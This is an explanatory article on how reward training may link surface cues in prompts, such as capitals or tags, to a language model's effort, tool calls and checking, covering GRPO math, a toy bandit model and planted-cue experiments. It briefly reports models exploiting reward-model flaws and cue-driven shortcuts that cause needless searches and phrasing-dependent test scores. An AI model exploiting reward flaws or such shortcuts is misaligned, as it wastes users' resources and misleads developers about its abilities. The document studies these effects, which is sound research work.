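# How Surface Cues in Prompts Become Tied to Effort in Reward-Trained Language Models

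## Surface cues, effort and reward training

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Many current models write out their reasoning before the part meant for the user. The length of that reasoning, how often the model rechecks its steps, and whether it calls outside tools such as a search engine all vary from prompt to prompt. Some of this variation is justified because some tasks are harder than others, but some may come from the wording alone. For example, a model may put more effort into a prompt written in capitals than into the same task written normally. One possible cause is the reward training that developers now give these models.

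A *surface cue* is a feature of a prompt's wording or format that does not change what the task requires. Suppose one user writes, "Write a function that returns the two closest numbers in a list," and another writes the same request with "IMPORTANT!!!" in front of it. Any function that is correct for the first user is correct for the second. Extra cases to handle or a request for tests would justify a longer answer to the second prompt, but it contains neither. A reason to think that a mistake would do more harm might also justify one, though it is harder to say whether "IMPORTANT!!!" supplies such a reason. If it does not, the capitals and exclamation marks are a surface cue. A tag in square brackets at the start of a question can also be one.

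### Reward training

A model that has only learned to predict text can already produce many different responses to one prompt, some better than others. In reward training, the developer samples several of these responses, scores each one, and adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The developer repeats this process thousands of times with other prompts.

When a task has a checkable result, a program can score the response by comparing a number with the known answer or running the model's code against test cases. When quality is a matter of judgment, developers train a second model, the *reward model*, on pairs of responses labeled to show which is better, then use it to score new responses.

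*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training with both rule-based rewards and learned reward models. For an early version, R1-Zero, the company sampled 16 responses to each question and rewarded only a correct final answer and reasoning placed between designated tags. It did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen language models exploit the reward models' flaws in long training runs. It did use them for general prompts when training the later R1 model, and it trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 response pairs that another language model had judged. That reward model scored only the final summary, so the length of the reasoning did not directly affect the helpfulness score.

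DeepSeek's training method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each response against the other responses to the same prompt. If response *i* earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model answers one question four times and gets it right three times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one has an advantage of about −1.73. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong one less likely.

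When the reward arrives only at the end of a response, as in the basic method in *DeepSeekMath*, every token in the response receives the same advantage, so a pointless third recheck inside a correct answer gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) points out for tasks that are too easy or too hard. On a question that the model always answers correctly, a reward for correctness therefore does not favour the shorter of two correct responses.

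R1-Zero's training neither rewarded nor penalized response length. Its responses still grew longer throughout training, while its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At least some of the added reasoning was presumably useful. But part of the growth in length came at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum response length and both length and accuracy jumped.

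### Measuring response effort

*Response effort* is the work a model does on a prompt. Researchers measure it by counting reasoning tokens, tool calls or the checks a model makes on its own steps, or by the length of the visible answer. Developers often treat these as one quantity. For example, Anthropic's effort setting for its Claude models covers text, tool calls and reasoning together. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* describes a model at higher effort as reading more files, running more tests and double-checking more before it returns to the user.

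The measures don't always match, though, and a token count alone shows little about what the tokens contain. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, gave the closest-numbers task to Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. It wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before producing a correct 12-line function. Of those tokens, 2,923 were for revising code, 1,541 for drafting it, and 211, or about 3%, for checking the solution.

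Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, looked for such differences across 2,801 annotated traces of the reasoning text that coding agents produced. (A coding agent is a model that edits and tests software through tools.) When the prompt told the agent to think deeply, the traces were 2.2 times as long, but the typical run contained no more hypotheses, evidence-gathering or checks. Runs in which the agent worked out an approach and then dropped it cost about 1.9 times as much as clean runs, but the median number of tool calls rose only from 7 to 8, so a researcher who counted only tool calls would nearly miss the abandoned approaches. Runs with the most redundant rechecking made 15 tool calls, against 6 in clean runs, and cost about 18 times as much.

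*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports that longer traces contain proportionally more verification, with a correlation of 0.53 between token count and the ratio of checking steps to solution steps. This correlation leaves roughly 70% of the variance in that ratio unexplained, so token count is a poor measure of how many checks a model makes on any one task.

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used another language model to label the rechecks in mathematical reasoning, and found that 85–95% only confirmed what the reasoning model had already written. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) split the reasoning of eight models at the first candidate answer. The reasoning after that point used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. A check that finds no error may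 still have been worth making if an error was likely enough beforehand. However, both groups found relatively more of this reflection on the easier problem sets, so a model's effort can fail to match what a problem needs even without a surface cue in the prompt.

Longer reasoning does not reliably go with correct answers either. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compared token counts with accuracy for eight model settings on four sets of hard mathematics and science questions, and found an average correlation of −0.59. But for the larger GPT-OSS model at its low reasoning level, more tokens went with higher accuracy on three of the four sets. Their own measure, the share of tokens for which the model's prediction keeps changing until its late layers, had an average correlation of +0.69 with accuracy. Calculating it requires access to the model's internal states,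 which outsiders do not have for closed models.

Hard problems produce both long reasoning traces and wrong answers, so a negative correlation between length and accuracy does not show that the extra reasoning lowered accuracy. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 had a median of four to six times as many reasoning tokens as successful ones, but the failures may have been on harder items. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) compares an incorrect run of 94,254 tokens by DeepSeek V4 Pro with a correct run of 18,599, but the two runs were on different problems. Difficulty also does not fully explain length. In maze experiments, *Performative Thinking?* (2025) attributes length to how far a maze was from the model's training examples, not to how much computation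 the maze required.

Comparisons on a fixed task are more informative. Huang and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on the same programming tasks with and without reasoning. Average accuracy was 76.5% with reasoning and 71.1% without it on one benchmark. On another, it was 69.5% with reasoning and 68.1% without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and the model used a median of over 2,000 reasoning tokens per task.

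### The cue effect

The same approach works for wording. A *counterfactual prompt pair* is two prompts that state the same task and differ only in the cue, like the two requests for the closest-numbers function. The *cue effect* is the difference in average effort between them:

ΔE = E[effort | task, cue] − E[effort | task].

Here E[...] stands for the average over many runs, and the second term refers to the task without the cue. Averages are necessary because a model's responses to one prompt differ from run to run. Say a model uses 900, 1,100, 1,000 and 1,000 reasoning tokens in four runs on the plain prompt, and 1,300, 1,500, 1,200 and 1,600 on the emphatic one. The averages are 1,000 and 1,400, so ΔE is +400 tokens. If the model made two checks on average under each wording, then ΔE measured in checks is zero. Both figures are right, and a result has to state which measure it uses. (These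 numbers are invented, and four runs would be too few for a real test.)

A *shortcut association* is a learned link from a surface cue to a behaviour that held in the training data but does not reflect what the task needs. A positive ΔE is not by itself a shortcut association. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) sets out the underlying distinction for reward training, between target and spurious features of a prompt. The target feature determines which behaviour the reward favours, while a spurious feature only tends to appear alongside it. In one of the paper's set-ups, the model earned reward for positive text when the prompt contained a film rating above 6 out of 10, which was the target feature. The spurious feature was the word "review" in front of the rating. As long as the two features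 always occur together, a model can earn full reward by relying on either.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, turned the idea into a test with two conditions for tool calls, such as a web search during a mathematics problem. The cue must make the call much more likely than the task alone would, and the call must not help solve the task. They measure the first condition as the rate of calls with the cue minus the rate without it, which is ΔE with tool calls as the unit of effort. The second condition is easy to overlook because the model can make a needless search, ignore the result and still answer correctly. It then receives the full reward, so training that rewards only final answers can leave the habit in place.

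### Emphasis, requests and stakes

An *effort request*, such as "Check your answer twice", explicitly asks the model to change its effort, so a model that checks twice is following an instruction. Most of the prompts that Weinberger and Hozez tested were effort requests, including one that told the agent to develop several approaches and implement the best. In their tests, restating the task at greater length barely changed the cost. *Emphatic phrasing*, by contrast, signals urgency or importance without asking for any particular extra work. A model can also receive an effort request that the user didn't write. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the company inserts the chosen effort level into the prompt, so an experiment on capital letters has to hold that setting constant.

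Real prompts often combine surface cues with instructions. *Prompt Engineering Gaps* (2026), a personal research page, quotes Anthropic's advice to tone down lines such as "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which may otherwise use tools too readily. This line contains both capitals and a command to use a tool, so either could cause the overuse. Separating their effects would require a comparison with the same command in lower case.

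Emphasis is harder to judge when it carries real information about what a mistake would cost. Suppose one more check costs *c* and has a probability *p* of catching an error that would cause a loss *L*. The check is worth making when *pL* is greater than *c*. If *p* is 2% and the check costs one cent, checking for an error that would cost 20 cents is not worthwhile, because the expected saving is only 0.4 cents. If the error would cost ten dollars, the expected saving is 20 cents and the check is worth making. The right amount of effort can therefore differ between two requests for the same function. If people mostly write "IMPORTANT" when *L* is high, the word is evidence about *L*, and it is reasonable for a model to check more after reading it.

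The defence from stakes therefore depends largely on whether emphasis predicts stakes in the prompts that people actually write. An experiment that adds capitals to tasks at random cannot settle this, because the capitals carry no information within the experiment but that fact is not available to the model. Even if emphasis does predict stakes, this would not justify extra work on a question where another check could not catch an error, or longer text that contains no additional checking.

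High stakes can also be a reason to do less work. In one condition of *Under Pressure* (2026), a study of emotional wording and small language models, the follow-up message says that a system is down and adds, "Every minute costs real users." A quicker answer would be sensible if delay loses users. The message then tells the model to ship something that works on the visible inputs, which is a request for less than a full solution. If the model's effort differs between this message and a calm one, the cause could be the urgent tone, the stated loss of users or the instruction.

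### Three claims

The claim that reward training has taught a model to put more effort into prompts with words in all capitals combines three claims, and each needs separate evidence.

1. **The cue changes effort.** Counterfactual prompt pairs can establish this on a finished model, without any knowledge of how its developer trained it.
2. **The task does not warrant the change.** This takes a separate judgment of need, for instance a test of whether the extra work improves the answers, together with some argument that the cue carried no information about stakes.
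3. **Reward training caused it.** A finished model cannot show this by itself. The text from which a model first learned language may already contain more careful replies to urgent messages, and a model can pick up the same pattern when it learns from example answers. Evidence for this claim has to compare the model before and after reward training, or compare training runs that differ only in whether the cue was present.

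The most direct harm from such a link is wasted computation. Anthropic counts reasoning, tool use and checking against a user's usage limit, so needless effort leaves less for other tasks. Conversely, a model that had learned to reserve effort for emphatic prompts might put too little into a serious request that is calmly worded. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far, and Yang and colleagues did not test for it.

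They did find that a learned cue can make test scores depend on phrasing. One of their cues was an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. After reward training with that cue attached to factual questions, their model scored 81.6% on school mathematics problems with the instruction and 93.4% without it. Before training, the scores were 89.0% and 90.0%. The trained model would therefore have ranked below its untrained version on a test that used the tags, but above it on a test that didn't. Two other cues produced much smaller gaps after training, of 1.4 and 2.8 points.

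## How reward training could tie a cue to effort

Reward training would link emphasis to effort most directly if extra effort earned more reward on emphatic prompts than on plain ones. This can happen even if the emphasis itself doesn't affect the score.

### A common cause

Suppose people write more forcefully, using more capitals, when a task is hard. A second check is also more likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one on a hard task. Difficulty then leads to capitals in the prompt and, separately, makes extra effort more useful. Capitals and well-rewarded effort occur together in training, and the model can get much of the available reward by treating capitals as a sign that effort will help. The *cue-need correlation* is how strongly a cue's presence in the training prompts correlates with a real need for the behaviour.

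High stakes could work the same way, but only under some kinds of reward. An automatic check gives the same score whether a number is a homework result or a drug dose. High stakes increase the reward for effort only if a rater, or a reward model trained on raters' judgments, takes the stakes into account.

There is only indirect evidence that people write more emphatically when more is at stake. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 249,834 conversations with Claude into tiers by how much harm an error could do and how hard it would be to undo. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns in the lowest tier and 12.4 in the highest, and the rated precision of users' language was 21% higher in the highest tier. But the study did not count capitals or exclamation marks, and more precise prompts may require more work. Some users did add urgency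 or emotional pressure after Claude had refused or resisted a request, but that emphasis may be unrelated to how hard the task is.

### Two possible routes

One way a cue could become tied to effort is by changing which responses raters prefer, whether the raters are people or models. A rater who sees "IMPORTANT!!!" may prefer the fuller of two answers, even if the same rater would have chosen the shorter one for the plain prompt. A reward model trained on such judgments would reward length more when the prompt is emphatic. This differs from a general preference for long answers, which rewards length on plain prompts too. Here the reward itself depends on the wording, so a model that works harder on emphatic prompts has correctly learned what raters like, and any mistake lies in the raters' judgments. The effect would also appear first in whatever the reward model scores, which for DeepSeek's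 helpfulness reward model was the final summary and not the reasoning.

A cue can also become tied to effort through the training tasks, without a rater. A developer might merge an easy set of programming exercises with a hard set whose template happens to begin every task with "ATTENTION". The word would then mark the hard tasks perfectly, even though nobody intended it to mean anything. Yang and colleagues planted this kind of correlation on purpose, using tags instead of emphasis.

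Both routes are hypotheses for emphatic phrasing. A researcher could test the rater route by collecting ratings of the same two answers under both wordings. Testing the task route requires counting how often emphatic wording appears in easy and hard training prompts, which only someone with access to the training data can do.

### A toy model

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) point out that reward training with one score per response amounts to a *contextual bandit*. In this type of learning problem, the learner sees a context (here, the prompt), takes one action (the whole response) and receives a reward (the score).

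A very small bandit is enough to show how a cue gains influence. Let the model choose between high and low effort, with

P(high effort) = σ(b + w_t·t + w_c·c).

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The feature t is 1 if the task needs high effort and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 if the prompt carries the cue and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the general tendency b and the two weights w_t and w_c.

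High effort raises the expected reward by 0.4 on a task that needs it and lowers it by 0.4 on a task that does not. Half the tasks need it. The cue appears on 90% of those and on 10% of the rest. (All these numbers are invented.)

Training moves each weight along the gradient of the expected reward, meaning the rate at which the reward rises as that weight rises. For w_c this is

E[p(1 − p)·c·Δ],

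where p is the probability of high effort on a prompt and Δ is what high effort gains or loses there. For w_t, the feature t takes the place of c. If b and both weights start at zero, p is 0.5 everywhere and p(1 − p) is 0.25. Each kind of prompt then contributes as follows.

| Prompt | Share of prompts | Δ | Push on w_t | Push on w_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs effort, has cue | 45% | +0.4 | +0.045 | +0.045 |
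| Needs effort, no cue | 5% | +0.4 | +0.005 | 0 |
| Needs no effort, has cue | 5% | −0.4 | 0 | −0.005 |
| Needs no effort, no cue | 45% | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | +0.05 | +0.04 |

The push on the cue is 80% as strong as the push on real need, although the cue does not affect the reward. In general, the first push on w_c is 0.05 times the difference between how often the cue appears on tasks that need effort and how often it appears on other tasks, so it is 0 if cue and need are independent. Emphasis is probably far rarer in ordinary prompts than in this example. If it appeared on 6% of the tasks that need effort and 4% of the others, the push would be only 0.001.

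One update with a step size of 10 sets w_t to 0.5 and w_c to 0.4. On an easy task, the model then still has a 50% chance of choosing high effort without the cue, but about a 60% chance with it, even though high effort loses reward there. Further training can correct this, because easy prompts with the cue push w_c down. But hard prompts with the cue push it up and are nine times as common, so w_c starts to fall only when p(1 − p) is more than nine times as large on the easy prompts as on the hard ones. If the model still chose high effort on half of the easy prompts with the cue, w_c would fall only if the model also chose it on more than 97% of the hard prompts with the cue.

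The toy model also assumes that the learner knows t exactly, whereas a real model has to estimate from the prompt how much effort a task needs. If it could not estimate this at all, following the cue would be the best policy. High effort would gain 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32 on average on an emphatic prompt and lose 0.32 on a plain one. This policy would stop making sense once emphasis in users' prompts no longer tracked need. Real models presumably fall between knowing t exactly and being unable to estimate it. Cruz and colleagues found that reward-trained models rely more on features that are easier to extract, and capitals are easy to detect, while difficulty often is not.

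### When needless effort costs nothing

A reward for correctness alone often does not penalize wasted effort. In the toy model, this changes the loss of 0.4 on easy tasks to 0, which removes the push of −0.005 from the table and raises the total push on w_c to 0.045. The larger effect comes later. Every contribution from an easy prompt has Δ as a factor, so these contributions stay at zero for the rest of training, and easy prompts cannot push w_c back down however much effort the model wastes on them.

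GRPO with a correctness reward has the same gap. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the exact update for one prompt when rewards are 0 or 1. If k of G responses are correct, the update is

(√(k(G − k)) / G) × (mean gradient of the correct responses − mean gradient of the incorrect ones).

A response's gradient here is the direction to move the weights to make that response more likely. With eight responses, the factor in front is 0.5 when four are correct, about 0.33 when seven are, and 0 when all eight are. So an emphatic prompt that the model always answers correctly has no effect on the weights, however long the responses are.

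Many developers add a *KL penalty*, which grows as the trained model's behaviour moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model at the start of reward training. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when all rewards in a group are equal, only this penalty can still change the weights. The penalty would weaken a cue effect that reward training had created but protect one that the starting model already had.

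Needless effort can reduce reward in other ways too. Longer reasoning sometimes ends in a wrong answer or reaches the maximum response length, and a developer can penalize length directly. Some evidence suggests that reward training reduces a model's reliance on irrelevant features when that reliance causes errors. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) compares accuracy on mathematics problems with and without irrelevant material added. In one series of training runs, the relative drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to around 17% over 2,000 steps with automatically checked rewards. A model loses the reward when irrelevant material leads it to a wrong answer, but an unnecessary check of a correct answer usually doesn't affect the reward.

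Taken literally, the version without a penalty also raises the general tendency b, with a first push of 0.05, and nothing ever lowers it. With enough training, the model would put high effort into every prompt, and the cue effect would shrink again because the cue would have less room to raise effort. A lasting cue effect therefore needs something that keeps effort on plain prompts below the maximum, such as limited training or a modest length penalty.

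The other consequence is that w_c rises even when cue and need are independent. If half of all prompts carry the cue, the first update to w_c is 0.025, because hard prompts with the cue raise it and easy ones leave it unchanged. This depends partly on the arbitrary choice to code a missing cue as 0. If it were coded as −1, the first update would be zero. The toy model probably overstates this effect. Yang and colleagues also did not penalize needless searches, yet their cue effect largely vanished once the tag's correlation with search tasks fell to 70%.

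### How a shared cue gets credit

All the responses in a GRPO group answer the same prompt, so the cue is present for all of them or for none. GRPO therefore never compares a response to an emphatic prompt with a response to a plain one, and it may seem that training cannot assign any credit to the cue.

The comparison within the group shows only that high effort did better than low effort on this prompt. To make high effort more likely there, training has to change weights that are active on the prompt, and the cue's weight is one of them. For example, if a hard emphatic prompt gets two high-effort responses that are correct and two low-effort responses that are wrong, the factor in GRPO's update is 0.5. In the toy model, the difference between the two mean gradients is 1 for b and for each weight whose feature is present, so b, w_t and w_c each receive a push of +0.5.

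On a hard plain prompt, the same outcome raises b and w_t by 0.5 and leaves w_c unchanged, because c is 0. On an easy emphatic prompt where the high-effort responses were wrong and the low-effort ones were right, b and w_c would each fall by 0.5. The weight on the cue therefore sums the results from all the emphatic prompts in training. It grows if high effort did better than low effort on more of those prompts than it did worse, even though no single group compares prompts with and without the cue.

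A real network's parameters respond to many properties of a prompt at once, with no single weight for capitals. An update that raises effort on one emphatic prompt can therefore also raise it on others that share its wording. Only training experiments can measure how far the effect carries over.

### The pretraining explanation

A model may also have learned the link during *pretraining*, the first stage of training, from text in which people answer urgent messages more carefully than casual ones. Reward training would then only preserve or amplify it.

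Experiments with known pretraining data make amplification plausible. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models from scratch on mixtures of mathematical datasets, each with a recognisable solution format, then trained them with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The models quickly settled on the format of a single dataset. Before reward training, one model wrote 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in a second, more accurate format. Within one pass through the questions, it had switched almost entirely to the second. When the researchers doubled the amount of pretraining data in the first format, the starting proportions were similar, but the model settled on the first format and ended with lower accuracy.

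During reward training, a model pretrained on only one of these datasets increasingly used a single style of quotation mark around the descriptions in its code, although the style had no bearing on whether the answer was right. This shows that reward training can strengthen a pattern from pretraining that the reward does not require, though the pattern here is a habit of output and not a reaction to a cue in the prompt.

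Pretraining also limits which behaviors reward training can reinforce. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which produced it about 3.5% of the time beforehand, learned to do so after roughly 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. The toy model has the same limit, since the first push on w_c would fall from 0.04 to about 0.0016 if the model chose high effort on only 1% of prompts at the start. A model that already worked harder on emphatic prompts would produce more high-effort responses to them, so there would be more to reward.

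Reward training can amplify a cue's effect even when the cue is not correlated with the need for effort. Suppose pretraining leaves the toy model with b = −3 and w_c = 1. The probability of high effort on an easy task is then about 5% without the cue and 12% with it. If reward training raises b to −1 because effort generally increases reward, and w_c stays at 1, the probabilities become 27% and 50%. The gap grows from 7 to 23 percentage points.

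The weak point of the pretraining explanation is that human text could just as well link urgency with haste. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) added sentences such as "I'm in a big hurry right now" to questions for six released models. On three sets of questions, answers became 10.6%, 8.4% and 5.5% shorter on average. The added sentences could include a request for a quick answer, so the result does not isolate the effect of emphatic phrasing. Testing released models also cannot show which stage of training produced the habit. Still, given this result, the pretraining explanation needs to specify which kinds of urgent language go with care and which with speed. Emotional wording in general may have little effect. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) found that fixed emotional prefixes mostly produced small shifts in accuracy, but it did not report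 effort.

Pretraining cannot account for every cue effect. Before reward training, the model that Yang and colleagues used made almost no searches on mathematics problems, with or without their tags. After training, it made many searches when the tags were present. But tags whose meaning was unrelated to searching had little effect, so associations from pretraining may still have helped.

### What each account predicts

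The accounts make different predictions about *checkpoints*, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. The last column below shows what each account predicts if the developer repeats reward training with the cue placed on prompts at random.

| Account | Cue effect before reward training | Cue effect after it | After reward training with a random cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training creates the link | Near zero | Positive | Much smaller, and near zero if needless effort costs reward |
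| Reward training preserves a link from pretraining | Positive | About the same | About the same |
| Reward training amplifies a link from pretraining | Positive | Larger | Possibly still larger than before, if effort rises in general |

A cue effect that appears only after reward training would favour the first account but would not be conclusive, because a weak link can go undetected in a model that rarely chooses high effort. With b = −7 and w_c = 1, the toy model chooses high effort on 0.1% of easy plain prompts and 0.2% of easy emphatic ones, a difference few experiments would detect.

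A larger effect after reward training is also ambiguous, because the effect can grow without the link between cue and effort getting stronger. In the toy model, log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), can be used to check whether the link changed, because the difference in log-odds between the two wordings is exactly w_c. In the example where the effect rose from 7 to 23 points, this difference is 1 both before and after training. It would have grown if training had strengthened the link.

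*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) encountered this ambiguity with a different behaviour. The study measured how much more often models chose an action they had themselves judged wrong when a scenario included pressure than when it did not. In OLMo-3, an openly documented model, this excess was already present after *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. Later reinforcement learning added a small increase in probability, but the increase could no longer be distinguished from zero once the study corrected for the model's generally sharper preferences.

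The same study suggests that not everything a model learns before reward training comes from pretraining. Meta and the Allen Institute for AI each trained a chat model from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 weights, and only Meta's showed the excess. A cue effect could likewise come from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, if their writers put more effort into answering emphatic requests. To tell this apart from an effect of pretraining, researchers would need to compare a checkpoint from before supervised fine-tuning with one from just before reward training.

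## Training experiments with planted cues

Researchers can test whether reward training ties a cue to a behaviour by planting the cue in the training prompts. After training, they measure what the model does when the cue appears on a task where it should make no difference. No published test appears to have used capitals or other emphatic phrasing as the cue and measured effort. The closest experiment used tags as the cue and counted web searches.

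### Tags and needless searches

Yang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and gave it web search and a Python interpreter to run code it writes. They trained it with GRPO on 1,000 questions. Half were factual questions, where a search usually helps, and half were math problems from the DeepMath collection, where Python is more useful. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0.

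Each run used one cue, which appeared on every question in one half of the data and none in the other. Three cues suggested looking something up, so they went on the factual questions: the line "Source: [WEB_INDEX_742]", the tag "[REFERENCE]" and the instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. Three others suggested programming and went on the mathematics problems: the tag "[CODE]", the opening line of a Python script and a cell header from a Jupyter notebook (a document for running code interactively).

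The researchers then compared how often the trained model searched the web on counterfactual prompt pairs. They made these pairs from new DeepMath problems and from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that was not in the training data. The table gives the results for the three cues that had appeared on factual questions.

| Cue | Test | Searches with / without cue | Increase in points | Accuracy with / without cue |
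|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEB_INDEX line | DeepMath | 22.6% / 2.7% | +19.9 | 53.4% / 54.0% |
| WEB_INDEX line | GSM8K | 40.1% / 0.9% | +39.2 | 83.0% / 84.4% |
| Answer tags | DeepMath | 23.4% / 1.7% | +21.7 | 48.8% / 57.4% |
| Answer tags | GSM8K | 9.5% / 0.0% | +9.5 | 81.6% / 93.4% |
| REFERENCE tag | DeepMath | 9.5% / 1.8% | +7.7 | 56.4% / 57.8% |
| REFERENCE tag | GSM8K | 21.3% / 1.2% | +20.1 | 86.4% / 89.2% |

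The two controls were the model before training and a model trained on the same questions with no cue. In both, adding one of these cues to a mathematics problem changed the search rate by less than two points. The increases of 7.7 to 39.2 points therefore came from training with the cue present. This is good evidence that reward training can cause a shortcut association, at least between a tag and a tool.

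Accuracy did not fall in proportion to the number of needless searches. The WEB_INDEX line produced the most searches on GSM8K but lowered accuracy there by only 1.4 points. The answer tags lowered accuracy by 11.8 points while raising searches by 9.5. If the search rate is the share of problems with a search, those extra searches could not explain the whole loss even if every one had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Some of the loss probably came from the formatting instruction itself. On DeepMath, that instruction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points before training and by 5.2 after training without the cue, compared with 8.6 after training with the cue.

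Small differences in accuracy are hard to interpret because the researchers trained each model only once. On GSM8K problems with no cue in the prompt, the three models in the table scored 84.4%, 93.4% and 89.2%. Their training data differed only in the cue, so either the cue affects performance on problems without it or results vary by several points from run to run. The search results are more convincing because they are in the same direction for all three cues on both tests.

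### When the shortcut formed

The programming cues had no comparable effect. After training, the "[CODE]" tag raised Python use on factual questions by 0.7 points, and the notebook header lowered it by 0.3. The opening line of a Python script raised it by 5.2 points, but the same line raised it by 3.4 points before training and by 4.1 after training without the cue.

Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to what the model had learned. During training, its accuracy on factual validation questions rose from about 45% to about 75%, while its accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%. They conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool the model has learned to use reliably, and call this condition task competence.

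But the model started at about the same accuracy on both kinds of question, so the difference was in how much it improved. Searching evidently raised the reward on factual questions, while Python may have added little if the model could solve the mathematics problems by reasoning alone. A cue may therefore become tied to a behaviour only if the behaviour earns extra reward during that run, as the toy model also requires. For effort, this would mean that a cue can become tied to checking only while checking still improves scores.

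The researchers also swapped the cues to see whether their meaning mattered. Search-related cues on the mathematics problems produced no clear rise in Python use, which fits the first condition. Programming cues on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search. They infer that a cue works much better when its meaning suits the tool.

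With their controls taken into account, this second condition looks weaker on DeepMath, one of the two tests. A model trained without cues searched on 2.4% of plain DeepMath problems but on only 0.2% of those with the notebook header, so the header by itself discouraged searching. Training with the header turned that 2.2-point drop into a 3.5-point rise, a change of 5.7 points. The same calculation gives 6.7 points for "[REFERENCE]", whose meaning does suit searching. On GSM8K the two cues are far apart, at 0.6 points for the header and 18.7 for "[REFERENCE]". A programming cue on a mathematics problem may also steer the model towards Python, which would hide some of the link to searching.

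It is also unclear how to tell in advance which cues suit a tool. An instruction about answer tags has no obvious connection with web search. Yang and colleagues note that systems that answer questions from retrieved documents often use these tags, but without a separate measure of how well a cue suits a tool, this kind of explanation could fit almost any result.

An experiment with images suggests that a cue does not always need a relevant meaning for models to learn to use it. In *Of Chains and Gains*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models to rate the quality of photographs, and planted text cues that correlated with the human ratings. The models learned to use the cues even when the wording had nothing to do with quality, but the same text had no such effect when it was uncorrelated with the ratings. However, these cues helped predict the correct answer, so relying on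 them raised the reward directly. A search tag only indicates which tool is likely to help, and emphasis is similar, since "IMPORTANT!!!" does not reveal the answer to a programming task.

The third condition is a high cue-need correlation. The researchers varied the share of cued training prompts that were factual questions, but only for the answer tags. At 100%, the cue never appeared on a mathematics problem, while at 50% it gave no information about which kind of question followed.

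| Share of cued prompts that were factual | Increase in searches, DeepMath | Increase in searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

At 100%, no training example contradicted a rule such as "search when the answer tags are present". At 80%, one cued prompt in five was a mathematics problem, and the shortcut still formed. Yang and colleagues suggest that there may be a threshold between 70% and 80%, but leave open whether it holds for other cues or longer training. They ran each level only once, so it is uncertain whether the threshold exists, and a steep but gradual decline could have produced the same results. The DeepMath effect was larger at 50% than at 70%, which makes little sense unless chance can move the result by a couple of points.

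If a similar threshold held for emphasis, the capitals that users type would probably not signal need reliably enough to create a shortcut. A template that puts "ATTENTION" on every hard exercise easily would. But the training lasted only 30 steps of 64 prompts each, or 1,920 prompts, which is less than two passes through the data, while R1-Zero's training ran past 8,200 steps. Over that many updates, a weak correlation might have an effect, or the model might unlearn a shortcut that lowers reward.

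*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such short GRPO runs. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, a model trained on GSM8K gained 13 percentage points under strict scoring, which depends on the answer's format, but only 3 under lenient scoring. Most of what carried over was therefore the format. If short runs mainly teach surface habits, a shortcut that appears after 30 steps may be specific to early training.

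The results also come from a single 7-billion-parameter model and concern web searches, which are easy to count and which a model either runs or doesn't. Reasoning length, by contrast, can change gradually, and a model can add checks without any special command. No experiment has yet tested whether a cue can become tied to effort in the same way as to a tool call.

### Features that are easy to detect

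Three years earlier, Cruz and colleagues had compared pairs of target and spurious features that differed in how easy they were to detect. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue the openings of film reviews. Another model scored how positive the text was, and the reward favoured positive text when the target feature was present and negative text when it was absent.

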